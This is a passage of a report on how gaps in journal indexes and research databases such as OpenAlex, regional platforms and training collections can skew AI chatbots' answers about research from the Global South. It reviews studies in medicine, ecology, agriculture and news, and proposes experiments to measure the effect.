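- *A false statement.* A chatbot tells a nurse in Ghana that an infection is rare in local hospitals, although an unindexed survey found it in one patient in ten.
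- *A regional finding presented as universal.* The chatbot recommends a fertiliser dose to a Ghanaian farmer without mentioning that researchers tested it only in the Netherlands.
- *False agreement.* The chatbot reports that the studies agree, because its search missed the ones that don't.
- *Missing evidence reported as no evidence.* The chatbot replies that nobody has studied the question when somebody has.

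Most of the direct evidence comes from human reviewers, who have often repeated their analyses without the non-English papers. These tests measure the effect of language, which only partly overlaps with indexing. Scopus covers some journals in Chinese and Portuguese, and most of the African journals it omits publish in English.

### How missing studies change an average

In a *systematic review*, reviewers try to find every study relevant to a question. They may then combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, a kind of average that usually gives more weight to more precise studies.

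Suppose 20 studies have tested a farming method. Eight appeared in indexed journals and found an average effect of 0.40 on a common scale. The other 12 appeared in unindexed journals and found an average effect of 0.10. If every study counts equally, the average across all 20 is (8 × 0.40 + 12 × 0.10) ÷ 20 = 0.22. The method therefore looks nearly twice as effective to someone who reads only the indexed studies as to someone who reads all 20.

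The difference between the two answers is the missing studies' share of the total, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' results:

*change in the average = 12/20 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.18*

The omission matters only if both numbers are fairly large. If the unindexed studies had also averaged 0.40, leaving them out would make the estimate less precise but would not change it. If only one study in 20 were missing, and it had found 0.10 while the rest averaged 0.40, including it would lower the average by only 0.015. Study size also matters. If the twelve unindexed studies were small enough to get a third of the weight of an indexed study each, the full average would be 0.30.

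If the unindexed studies were badly run, 0.40 could be closer to the truth than 0.22. Both groups of studies could also be right about their own regions, if the method works well in northern Europe and hardly at all in West Africa. In that case 0.22 would be wrong for farmers in both places, and a good answer would give a separate figure for each region.

### Medical treatments

For most medical treatments, leaving out non-English papers changes little. *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 70 reports from IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments and medical tests. The reports drew on 2,328 publications, of which 126 (5%) were not in English. Removing these changed the conclusions of four reports. Hausner and colleagues also cite a 2021 review by Dobrescu and colleagues, in which using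 only English-language papers changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%).

In the four German reports, removing the papers changed the conclusions for 13 outcomes. For 12 of them, no usable data remained. Seven of those 12 had previously shown a statistically significant effect. The lost evidence was weak, however, because IQWiG's reviewers had rated all ten studies that supplied it as highly prone to bias.

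The thirteenth outcome is an example of false agreement. Two studies measured pain in patients who used a machine to move the shoulder after surgery, in addition to physiotherapy. One was in English and the other in German, and their results conflicted, so the reviewers drew no conclusion. Without the German study, they would have reported a hint of benefit.

Studies in languages other than English seldom change the average result of a medical review by much, partly because reviews include so few of them. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examines 129 reviews of child health. Nearly all the reviewers had looked for non-English studies, but these made up only 34 of the 780 studies they included (4.4%).

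Leaving out non-English studies also doesn't always make treatments look better than they are. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials*, which compares trials within 50 meta-analyses, reports statistically significant results in 41.7% of the non-English trials and 31.3% of the English ones. Reviewers used to assume the opposite pattern, with authors sending their positive results to English-language journals and their disappointing ones elsewhere. The non-English trials were also smaller and tended to be of lower quality. In *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews*, the average difference between English and non-English studies was not statistically significant, but adding the non-English studies made the overall estimates more precise.

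These tests all start from papers the reviewers had already found, usually in MEDLINE and similar databases. They show the effect of excluding a Chinese paper, but not the effect of missing one because no database the reviewer searched contained it.

### Reviews that searched Chinese databases

Comparing reviews that searched different databases comes closer to measuring the effect of indexing. *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2015) compares two reviews of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. One team searched ten databases, including Web of Science, without language restrictions. It included 151 studies, only five of them in Chinese. The other team searched MEDLINE and CNKI, a large Chinese database, and included 118 studies, 114 of them in Chinese. The two reviews had only four studies in common.

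Even so, the two teams reached almost the same answer. The first team estimated that the test detects 68% of people with the disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it. The second team's figures were 65% and 95%. The second team included only Chinese patients because it thought the test might perform differently in them. Missing more than a hundred studies made almost no difference to the estimate, although the first team could not have known that without looking.

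In traditional medicine, the choice of database can matter much more. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine Must Search Chinese Databases*, found 119 eligible trials of Chinese herbal medicine for heart disease, 115 of which were only in Chinese databases. They also compared two reviews of acupuncture for asthma. One team searched no Chinese databases, found 12 trials with 350 patients, and could not reach a conclusion. The other searched three, found 22 trials with 3,058 patients, and concluded that acupuncture helps. The reviews shared only one trial. The databases may not explain the whole disagreement, since the teams covered different years and the first team's main result came from comparisons with sham acupuncture.

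Twelve of the herbal trials tested whether the medicine prevented further attacks of angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease. The only one in the international databases found practically no effect, with a relative risk of 1.04, where 1 means that treated and untreated patients had the same risk. All 12 trials together gave a relative risk of 0.36, a 64% reduction. Wu and colleagues read the single trial as suggesting that the treatment doesn't work, but its result was so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 93% reduction to a sixteenfold increase. Someone who found only that trial should have concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

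Including the missing trials doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias*, examined 84 acupuncture reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Chinese-language trials made up 54% of the trials in reviews that searched Chinese databases and 15% in the others. The Chinese-language trials reported larger benefits, and 97% of them had a high or unclear risk of bias because patients and staff may have known who was getting the real treatment, compared with 51% of trials in other languages.

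The Chinese-language trials' weaknesses would be a good reason to distrust them if those weaknesses explained their larger benefits. Li and colleagues found no evidence that weak methods exaggerated results more in Chinese-language trials than in others. Among better-run trials, acupuncture still seemed to work better in Chinese patients, though these comparisons included only a handful of trials. The difference between the two sets of trials could therefore be partly error and partly a real difference between populations.

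The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, notes that language restrictions seem to matter more in complementary medicine than elsewhere, perhaps because more of the studies are in other languages. If so, the same should be true of any subject studied mainly in one region.

### Conservation and ecology

Research on wildlife and habitats often depends on local conditions, and much of it is not in English. For *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages and found 75,513 conservation documents from 2014, 35.6% of which were not in English.

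Leaving such work out can reverse a conclusion. In *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) looked for ecological meta-analyses by teams with at least one member based in Japan. Of the 40 articles they found, 36 used only studies in English. Only three teams had searched in both English and Japanese, and their articles contained four meta-analyses with enough data to compare studies in the two languages.

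One meta-analysis examined how biodiversity changes when farmers abandon rice fields. The 11 results from English-language papers showed an average gain, but the 47 from Japanese-language papers showed an average loss, as did the combined 58. All the fields were in Japan, so the difference did not come from comparing countries. Nearly all the results about plants, amphibians and fish came from Japanese-language papers. When Konno and colleagues accounted for the kinds of species and landscape, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. The English-language papers could all have been accurate about the species they covered and still have given the wrong impression of abandoned rice fields in general.

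The results of the other three meta-analyses changed less. Light's effect on the lifespan of evergreen leaves looked 7% stronger in the English-language studies than in the full set. In two meta-analyses of forest thinning, the results of the main comparison did not differ significantly by language. Four meta-analyses from one country cannot show how often conclusions reverse. The statistical tests may have exaggerated some differences, because they treated several measurements from the same study as independent.

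Konno and colleagues suggest several reasons why authors publish some of this work in Japanese. Japan has well-established scientific societies with their own journals, and conservation researchers often want to reach Japanese officials and land managers. International journals may also reject a study of a traditional Japanese landscape as too local.

A larger survey measured how often the only evidence is in a language other than English. For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) screened 419,679 papers in 326 journals and 16 languages. They found 1,234 non-English studies that tested whether a conservation measure worked, compared with 4,412 in an existing database of English-language studies. When they divided the world into squares two degrees of latitude and longitude across, 238 of the 353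 squares with non-English studies had no English-language study. The non-English studies also covered 217 bird species, 64 mammal species and 9 amphibian species that the English-language studies did not.

A manager who asked how to protect one of those birds might therefore hear that nobody had tested a method. According to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, most of the information about Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese. The additional evidence may be weak, because studies in 10 of the 16 languages used significantly less robust designs than English-language studies, such as measuring a site only after the work was finished. But a weak study of the right species may be more useful than a strong study of a different one.

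Medicine and ecology differ both in how much of their research is in languages other than English and in what reviewers want to know. Konno and colleagues point out that medical reviewers usually ask whether a treatment works in a single species, under controlled conditions, while ecologists combine results from many species and places. But some medical questions also depend on place, such as the rate of infection in Ghanaian hospitals. Finding that language rarely matters in trials of knee surgery does not make it safe to ignore a Ghanaian survey.

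### Agricultural research

Agriculture resembles ecology in this respect because crops, soils and pests vary over short distances. A large share of agricultural research has also been outside the selective indexes. *Why coverage matters* (2023), an article on the research-policy blog Leiden Madtrics, cites a 2001 study by the Indian information scientist Subbiah Arunachalam, which found that of 10,000 publications by Indian agricultural researchers, 78% were in Indian journals and 77% were not in Web of Science. The study is old, and Web of Science has since added many regional journals through ESCI. Still, the 77% figure shows that the 60% missing share in the invented farming example was plausible.

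The indexes also covered some subjects better than others. In a study of rice research from 2003 to 2012, Web of Science and Scopus included two to three times as large a share of the work on molecular biology and other topics more relevant to the Global North as of the work on plant protection and other topics that matter to small farmers in the Global South. Someone who relied on the indexes would get a distorted picture of rice research even when looking only for papers by Indian authors.

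A more recent check included 1,662 agricultural journals from all countries. Scopus covered 34% of them and Web of Science 26%. CAB Abstracts, a specialist agricultural database, covered 48%, and Dimensions about 70%. According to Leiden Madtrics, some journals found only in the broader databases had questionable editorial practices.

These figures show that much agricultural research is missing, but not that the missing studies would change the advice a farmer gets, because none of the figures compares the results of indexed and unindexed studies. The article argues that poor coverage makes experts in the Global South more likely to adopt technology designed for other climates. It cites an estimate by the economists Moscona and Sastry that unsuitable technology reduces farm productivity more in Africa and Asia than in Europe and the Americas. They measured unsuitability by comparing crop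 pests across countries. Their estimate does not separate the effect of poor indexing from the effect of too little research on tropical crops, and the article attributes the problem to both.

### Hindi questions answered from English sources

The clearest evidence that the choice of sources can change an AI model's answer comes from news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day stories from six BBC services, each in a different language. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% correct, compared with 89 to 91% for each of the other five services.

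One story in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. English-language sources gave 10 to 12%, and chatbots used those sources to answer. The two figures covered different periods and groups of workers, so the English one was not necessarily false. But the user had asked, in Hindi, about a particular report, and the chatbots gave a figure from other sources. Across all the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Asking in the local language evidently does not guarantee an answer based on local sources, although asking in Korean or Japanese had greatly raised their share in Google's health answers.

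The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant, and in another 33% it had used a source on the same subject with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3%. These figures are approximate, because the three models all agreed on only about half the errors.

Another result points to search as the problem. Without web search, the chatbots got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about the same as for American news. Searching raised GPT-5's score by 31 percentage points on the American questions but only 15 points on the Hindi ones. If the chatbots had just been bad at Hindi, they should have done worse on the Hindi questions without search too.

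Language alone cannot explain the gap, because the chatbots did nearly as well in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish as in English. Some of the gap arose because BBC Hindi published more stories on local affairs, transport and education, topics on which the chatbots did worse in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in Delhi would get.

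Suzgun and colleagues list four possible reasons why the chatbots relied on English sources. There may have been more English coverage of the events, or training on mostly English text may have shaped the models' choices. The search engines may have ranked English pages higher, or the models may have phrased their searches in a way that favoured those pages. Outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart without access to the companies' search systems. The questions were about news, so journal indexing could not have been one of the reasons.

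### Answers about "development"

A chatbot answering a broad question can leave out a whole school of thought without stating anything false. In *Insidious by Design*, the South African researchers McKenna and Tshuma (2026) put 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Most asked for short stories about people with different names. The other 16 came from asking each chatbot four questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

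When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, all four chatbots cautioned that the terms were too simple and then compared income, infrastructure and life expectancy. None mentioned the historian Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Nor did any mention Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe, who have also challenged mainstream ideas of development. On foreign aid, all four recommended much the same things, including local ownership and accountability to recipients. The economist Dambisa Moyo, who argues that aid itself harms Africa, appeared in only one of the 16 answers, as an example of the debate about aid.

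A student who asked all four chatbots could easily conclude that experts agree more than they do. But McKenna and Tshuma call the study small and exploratory, and it had no comparison group. They did not report how often the answers named European or American theorists. A short answer to a general question may name hardly anyone, and the prompts did not ask for competing theories. Researchers could usefully compare the chatbots by asking each one for the main theories of underdevelopment and counting which ones it included.

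Selective journal indexing probably does not explain these omissions. Rodney and Fanon are known mainly for books, which other scholars have cited widely in English. McKenna and Tshuma note that models can write about African thinkers when asked. The chatbots therefore had probably learned about these writers but did not bring them up unprompted.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

When a chatbot gives a worse answer about Ghana than about Britain, at least four things other than indexing could be responsible:

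- **Language skill.** The model may understand the local language less well. If so, it should make mistakes even when it has the right document. In the Hindi news test it seldom did.
- **Web availability.** The local study may exist only on paper, in a scanned PDF or on a website that search engines rarely visit. A free, easily found version should then help, whether or not Scopus covers the journal.
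- **The amount of research.** Perhaps nobody has measured the infection in that district. A reply that there is no evidence would then be correct, and no change to the index could improve it.
- **The quality of research.** A careful human reviewer might have rejected the missing study as well, as happened with many of the weaker papers in the German reports.

These explanations overlap with indexing. If universities reward papers in indexed journals, an Indian agronomist has a reason to study what those journals tend to publish instead of local crops, which would reduce the amount of local research. A Ghanaian journal that cannot get into Scopus may also attract less money for its website. An experiment that holds the amount and availability of research constant measures only how indexing affects studies that people can already read.

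### How an experiment could isolate indexing

Researchers could test this effect by changing the library a model searches and keeping everything else the same. For the farming question, they would collect all 20 studies and build three libraries:

| Library | Contents | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 20 studies | 0.22 |
| Indexed | The eight studies in indexed journals | 0.40 |
| Random | Eight studies drawn at random from the 20, with many repeats | 0.22 on average |

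A model might answer differently simply because it has fewer studies to read, so the researchers need random libraries for comparison. If answers from the indexed library consistently differ from the average across the random libraries, the selection of studies must be responsible. That selection could still favour a country or a language. To test whether this explains the difference, the researchers would also need random libraries with the same mix of countries and languages as the indexed one.

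They would give the model a full English text of every study to remove differences in language and availability. They would also remove the names of journals and universities, since these labels alone can change a model's judgement. A second run with the original texts and labels would show how much these factors add.

The experiment would need many questions, including some where unindexed studies should not matter, such as the accuracy of a standard blood test. One way to choose topics is to adapt the method of *Comprehensive literature searches and trial quality* (2003), which compares trials indexed in MEDLINE with those that are not, within 66 meta-analyses. Grouping trials by whether Scopus covers their journals would show where the two groups' results differ most.

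Judging the answers requires a standard that does not depend on the index. Independent reviewers could assess all 20 studies without knowing where they were published, then check each answer for the four harms. For clinical questions, national treatment guidelines could serve as a second standard. The right antibiotic depends on which drugs still work against local bacteria, so a model that gave a Ghanaian doctor the antibiotic recommended in Britain could be wrong even if every paper it cited was sound. The researchers would have to check how each guideline committee had searched, because a committee that used only Scopus would miss the studies Scopus omits.

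Recall needs a different test, since nobody outside a company can change what its model has learned. Researchers could train two small models on collections of equal size, one with only indexed articles and one with a random selection. For commercial models, they could turn search off and ask for the main finding of each article in a matched pair. The two articles would share a subject, country, year and language and be equally easy to access, but only one would be in a Scopus journal.

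They would also have to decide whether to match the articles by citation count. Without matching, a difference in recall might only reflect that the indexed articles were better known. But indexing could affect a model partly by bringing an article more citations, and matching would remove that part of the effect. Reporting the results with and without matching would show how much of the difference is associated with citations, but not whether indexing caused the extra citations.

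## Widening the indexes and the training collections

The obvious remedy for missing scholarship is to add it to the databases that AI tools search or to the text that models learn from, and several projects have done this on a large scale. Researchers have measured how much scholarship these projects hold and how accurate their records are, but there is very little evidence on whether the additions help a model recall or judge regional research.

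### How OpenAlex gathers its records

OpenAlex started with the records of Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that closed in 2021, and its other main source is Crossref. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) lists several smaller sources, including PubMed, the Directory of Open Access Journals, research repositories and crawls of the web. A work with no citations can be included as long as it has a usable record.

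The surest way for a journal to get into OpenAlex is to register DOIs with Crossref. Among journals that use Open Journal Systems, Chavarro and colleagues found that OpenAlex included at least one article from 97% of those with Crossref DOIs, compared with 71% overall. Paying a small journal's registration costs and training someone to register its DOIs is therefore a fairly reliable way to get it included.

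Many of the records are incomplete, however. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that 57% of Global South articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals had no references in OpenAlex. OpenAlex could therefore hold every article that cites a journal like the hypothetical one in Surabaya and still miss most of the citations.

### Papers labelled as English

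Until late 2025, OpenAlex identified an article's language by running a detection program on the abstract, or on the title if there was no abstract. Many Chinese and Indonesian journals supply abstracts in English, so the program often labelled their articles as English. It could recognise only 55 languages, not including Serbian, so OpenAlex appeared to contain no Serbian articles.

Céspedes and colleagues checked the language of 5,747 OpenAlex articles by hand and estimated that 14.7% of the database's language labels were wrong. About 5.5 million Chinese articles, 4 million Russian ones and 3.6 million Korean ones were labeled as English. According to the labels, 75% of OpenAlex's articles from 2000 to 2020 were in English, but the corrected estimate was 68%, compared with 96% in Web of Science.

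A reader who limited a search to Chinese would have missed those 5.5 million articles, and so would a developer who relied on the labels to collect Chinese text for training.

OpenAlex's language labels for Spanish and Portuguese were right more than 90% of the time. Céspedes and colleagues think this may be because Latin America has well-run repositories, such as SciELO and Redalyc, that supply OpenAlex with good records. If so, a region that builds its own platform also improves how it is represented in OpenAlex.

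### Missing Chinese articles and Indonesia's high rank

Much of China's research appears only in Chinese. In 2023, the country's Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 articles, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals covered by Web of Science's science index. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and tests how much of the Chinese-language literature OpenAlex holds. It uses 1,987 journals from a well-known Chinese list of core journals and takes the full record of each journal's articles from Wanfang Data, a Chinese database company where one of the researchers works.

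OpenAlex included 734 of the journals (37%). The share ranged from 70% in biology to 8% in literature, with politics and law at 15%. OpenAlex held only 24% of the articles from the journals it included. Chinese librarians and scholars had already selected these journals as important, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the gap.

A more likely cause is that OpenAlex lost a source of records. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* examined papers from China that OpenAlex labelled as English. Between 2003 and 2011, 60 to 70% of them came from CNKI, the largest Chinese research database. By 2016 almost none did, perhaps because CNKI had restricted access from abroad. Nearly all the earlier CNKI papers checked in the study were actually in Chinese.

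DOIs have not solved this problem, because Chinese-language journals usually register them with one of two Chinese agencies. Zhang and colleagues note that, unlike Crossref, neither agency offers its records for easy bulk download. A DOI helps a journal get into OpenAlex only if the agency that issued it shares the record.

Indonesia ranked among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex for 2022, but not in other databases. This could mean that OpenAlex overcounts Indonesian papers, but the other databases may undercount them. Nearly half of the journals that Khanna and colleagues studied are Indonesian, and the selective indexes cover few of those. There is better evidence that OpenAlex overstated how much Indonesia publishes in English. In samples of papers labelled as English, a fairly large share of the Indonesian ones were in another language, compared with few of the French and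 South Korean ones.

OpenAlex also counts some editorials and book reviews as research articles, which could raise any country's total. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies Between OpenAlex* compared 6.6 million records that OpenAlex shares with Web of Science. About 304,000 were articles or reviews in OpenAlex but something else in Web of Science. OpenAlex was wrong in 93.5% of a checked sample of these, which suggests that about 4% of the shared records are misclassified in this way. The rate could be quite different for Indonesian journals, since few of them are in Web of Science.

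### What the rebuild changed

In November 2025 OpenAlex replaced its software with a new system called Walden. OpenAlex announced that it had added 190 million works, and OpenAlex (2026) later gave the new total as 477 million. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the database before and after the change, using records with DOIs from 2018 to 2024:

| | September 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
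| Journal articles and reviews | 34.9 million | 35.2 million | +1% |
| Records from repositories | 7.1 million | 45.4 million | +540% |
| Articles labelled diamond open access | 2.5 million | 8.9 million | +249% |
| Articles labelled gold open access | 9.2 million | 5.4 million | −42% |

Most of the growth came from repositories and similar sources, and many of the new items are datasets or software. The number of journal articles hardly changed, so the six million additional diamond articles are mostly ones that OpenAlex already had and relabelled. Anyone comparing the two versions could easily mistake this relabelling for rapid growth in diamond publishing.

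The small rise in journal articles may not reflect how much coverage of the Global South changed, because Haupka counted only records with DOIs and did not separate countries. A million new Indonesian articles without DOIs, for example, would not appear in this comparison. The figures also don't show whether small journals now have better reference lists, because Haupka reports the increase in references for the 20 largest publishers. Elsevier's articles alone gained more than 16 million.

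The change to language labels is better supported. *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (Holmberg Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language detection programs on different combinations of title, abstract and journal name, using articles whose language people had already checked. FastSpell, working from titles alone, gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Speed matters because the program has to process hundreds of millions of records.

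OpenAlex then adopted one of the methods they recommended. *A Better Way to Detect Language in OpenAlex* reports that staff reviewed a random sample of works whose language label had changed and found the new label correct in the "vast majority" of cases. The new system also corrected about 75% of the mix-ups between Danish and Norwegian that a Danish team had reported. OpenAlex did not publish a new overall error rate to compare with the old 14.7%.

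Some errors will probably remain, because a program that checks only titles cannot identify an article's language when the title has been translated. Many of the Chinese records came from CNKI's English-language site, and even a perfect detector will label those articles as English if their records contain only English titles.

In February 2026, Priem (2026) announced in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* corrections to 44 million OpenAlex works that had the wrong repository attached, or none. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that it added about 4.6 million records from Japanese repositories, replacing 74 connections that had been failing. OpenAlex did that work under a contract. A similar contract with a Chinese or Indonesian platform might add more regional scholarship than any software improvement, though poorer countries may struggle to pay for one.

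Borrego and Urbano warn that OpenAlex has been adding sources while a backlog of reported errors grows. They think the most effective remedy is for publishers to deposit better records with Crossref.

### Platforms that regions run themselves

Regional platforms have existed for longer than OpenAlex, and some hold whole articles as well as records. Debat, Okafor and colleagues, in *How the Global South is reshaping scholarly communication*, compiled their sizes in August 2025:

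| Platform | Region | Launched | Contents | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciELO | Latin America | 1997–98 | 1,654 journals, about 693,000 articles | Brazilian research agencies |
| Redalyc | Latin America | 2002 | 1,727 journals, over 782,000 articles | University grants |
| African Journals Online | Africa | 1998 | 893 open access journals, about 263,000 articles | Donors |
| Garuda | Indonesia | 2010 | More than 1 million articles | Government |
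| NCPSSD | China | 2016 | 2,467 journals, more than 26 million articles | Government |

NCPSSD covers only philosophy and the social sciences, yet it has 26 million articles, about 17 times as many as OpenAlex held from the 734 core Chinese journals across all subjects.

These platforms leave journals out too. Kulczycki and colleagues counted 5,640 active journals in Brazil alone, more than three times the number in all of SciELO. A developer who added SciELO to a search tool would still miss most of the region's journals.

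The platforms and national lists judge journals by different rules from Scopus. African Journals Online uses a framework in which journals can earn up to three stars for their publishing practices, which gives editors a next step to aim for. In China, a group led by Peking University Library chooses the core journals that Zhang and colleagues studied, and has revised the list every three years since 2008. Only journals published in Chinese in mainland China are eligible, so the list's language rule is as strict as any in Web of Science but favours Chinese.

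Adding a regional platform may bring in many new journals but not much text. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) compared databases' holdings from Africa-based journals for 1996 to 2022. Scopus and Web of Science each had more articles than African Journals Online, although they covered fewer journals. The smaller journals may still be the only source on some local questions.

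### The argument over an African citation index

Some African scholars want Africa to have its own citation index. Mills and Asubiaro trace the idea to the Nigerian information scientist Williams Nwagwu, who led an attempt to create one in the 2000s for CODESRIA, a pan-African council for social science research. Nwagwu argued that the international indexes impose one standard of scholarly performance on everyone. A conference in the Netherlands endorsed the proposal in 2006, but governments, donors and the African Development Bank did not fund it.

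Elsevier was interested in attaching an African index to Scopus. Some people at CODESRIA favoured the offer, but others feared it would strengthen the company whose influence they wanted to reduce. Negotiations stalled in 2017, and CODESRIA, which was short of money, decided that training researchers and publishing their work mattered more.

Mills and Asubiaro revived the idea of an African journal index in 2022 with Nigerian colleagues. Their African Research Visibility Initiative plans to cover about 1,000 active journals in all the continent's scholarly languages.

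The best argument for such an index is that it could count citations the selective indexes miss. If agronomists in Ghana and Togo cite a local journal, an index covering the journals they publish in would record those citations. Universities could then reward influential local work, and search tools could use the citation counts to rank it. African journals could also show that researchers use them without needing citations from European and American authors.

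The main argument against an African index is that universities might treat it as a lower tier for journals that failed to get into Scopus. Something similar has happened to ESCI, which is part of Web of Science but which Wikipedia's essay on journals does not accept as evidence of influence. At Covenant University in Nigeria, a listing in the new index would not help a journal qualify as "international" under the present definition. South Africa has partly avoided this problem because its subsidies also reward articles in nationally accredited journals. An African index would need similar official backing, because making articles easier to find does not by itself help their authors get promoted.

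The index would also have to leave journals out. Ulrichsweb lists about 2,200 active journals from sub-Saharan Africa, more than twice as many as the initiative plans to include. Its proposed criteria are modest, requiring basic technical standards and a record of publishing on time, but the *West African Journal of Medicine*, which Scopus dropped, might have failed the timeliness requirement here too.

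AI tools would not automatically search even a successful index. Web of Science hosts the SciELO Citation Index, but Clarivate's research assistant searches only the Core Collection. If CODESRIA had accepted Elsevier's offer, African journals could also have ended up in a separate index that the company's AI tools did not search. An index that openly shared its abstracts and citation data would be more useful to independent search tools.

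Mills and Asubiaro conclude that lasting funding for national and regional research infrastructure may be more urgent. In the meantime, registering DOIs and improving records would make journals easier to find without creating a new ranking for universities to misuse.

### Common Corpus

A training collection can also include regional scholarship on purpose. Common Corpus contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its Open Science part has 19.2 million documents and 281 billion tokens. Langlais and colleagues built this part mainly by searching OpenAlex for documents marked as public domain, CC BY or CC BY-SA, then following the links to the full texts, most of them PDFs. CC BY allows any use that credits the author, and CC BY-SA also requires people to share adaptations on the same terms.

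| Source | Tokens | Share of Open Science |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 191.6 billion | 68% |
| French research | 47.0 billion | 17% |
| Spanish research | 16.5 billion | 6% |
| "Open Science Pile" | 11.1 billion | 4% |
| German research | 7.8 billion | 3% |
| arXiv | 7.2 billion | 3% |

This collection includes languages other than English, unlike the English-only collections that preceded it, but nearly 85% of its documents are in English. Langlais and colleagues added some European sources because OpenAlex covered them poorly. They list no separate part for research in Portuguese, Indonesian, Arabic or Chinese, although the OpenAlex part may include some.

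Common Corpus contains more text in Maltese than in Chinese. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes its laws and many other documents in all its official languages. A collection of open text reflects which institutions have released documents, so its coverage can be as uneven as that of any journal index.

The licence rule excludes some work from the journals that a wider collection might help. Mills and Asubiaro published their article on the African citation index in *Global Africa*, a journal from Senegal, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The article is free to read, but it does not qualify for Common Corpus. Free articles whose OpenAlex records list no licence do not qualify either. Small journals could often fix this by choosing a suitable licence and stating it in their records, if their authors agree.

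Langlais and colleagues trained two small models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on the collection. They tested the models on grammar in many languages, on choosing the right ending for a story, and on identifying causes and effects. On grammar, the larger model scored 0.797, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 model of similar size (0.799). On the other two tests, it scored 0.526 and 0.541, where guessing would give 0.5, and Gemma did better on both. None of the tests covered research, so the results cannot show whether the models answer questions about Latin American or African findings better than other models do.

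The effect on recall may not be large, for two reasons. First, Langlais and colleagues report that recent large models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so all of Open Science would make up only 0.8 to 2% of such a collection, and its Spanish part about 0.1% at most. Second, if models recall highly cited work because it appears in many other texts, adding a single copy of a Ghanaian survey may not be enough for a model to recall its findings.

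Common Corpus would make it fairly easy to test whether including Spanish research changes what a model knows. Each document is labeled with its language and collection, so researchers could train the same small model with and without the Spanish research, replacing the missing part with other text of equal length, and ask both versions about findings from it. Training the smaller of the two existing models took the equivalent of 2,944 hours on one high-end graphics chip, which is within reach of a well-funded university. However, a model of that size may remember few findings from any source, so failing to recall these would not prove that the same text is useless to a larger model.

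### Bloom and Latam-GPT

BigScience used several research collections for Bloom, including the French archive HAL. HAL broadens the range of languages, but France is a rich country with a strong research system, so its papers do little to fill the gaps in African or Latin American scholarship. A small version of Bloom was evaluated on the same three tests as the Common Corpus models, and none of those tests covered knowledge of research.

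Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America. A regional model may be trained on local laws, newspapers and school materials but few journals. Whether Latam-GPT can be expected to answer questions about Latin American research better than other models depends on how many full articles its developers took from sources such as SciELO, Redalyc and university repositories. A fair test would compare it with a similar model trained without those articles, since a newer or larger model might do better for unrelated reasons.

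### Weak papers, bad scans and consent

Wider collections let in more bad papers along with the good ones. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex merges two unrelated journals that advertise the same serial number, so a possibly fraudulent journal appears under the identity of a real one. The danger is greater for search than for training. One worthless article among 19 million documents will hardly affect what a model learns, but if a search tool returns it for a question about a rare disease, that article could determine the whole answer. Developers can reduce this risk without going back to Scopus, for instance by checking whether the Directory of Open Access Journals lists the journal.

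Poor scans are harder to deal with. Langlais and colleagues made several programs to find and repair errors introduced when software turns scanned pages into text. One of them, OCRoscope, checks every sequence of seven words with a language detector and counts how many seem to be in a different language from the document overall. The detector tends to misidentify the language of garbled words, so a high count suggests a bad scan. But OCRoscope uses CLD2, the detector that gave low scores to English web pages from Asia, so it might flag a clean article that mixes two languages as damaged.

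Another program, OCRonos, corrects the errors. It seldom changes words that were right, but Langlais and colleagues warn that it may rewrite badly damaged text instead of restoring it. That may do little harm in an old newspaper, but in a hospital survey it could replace an unreadable infection rate with a false one. The program was trained on historical and government documents, not research papers, so developers should test it on scientific text before relying on it for figures.

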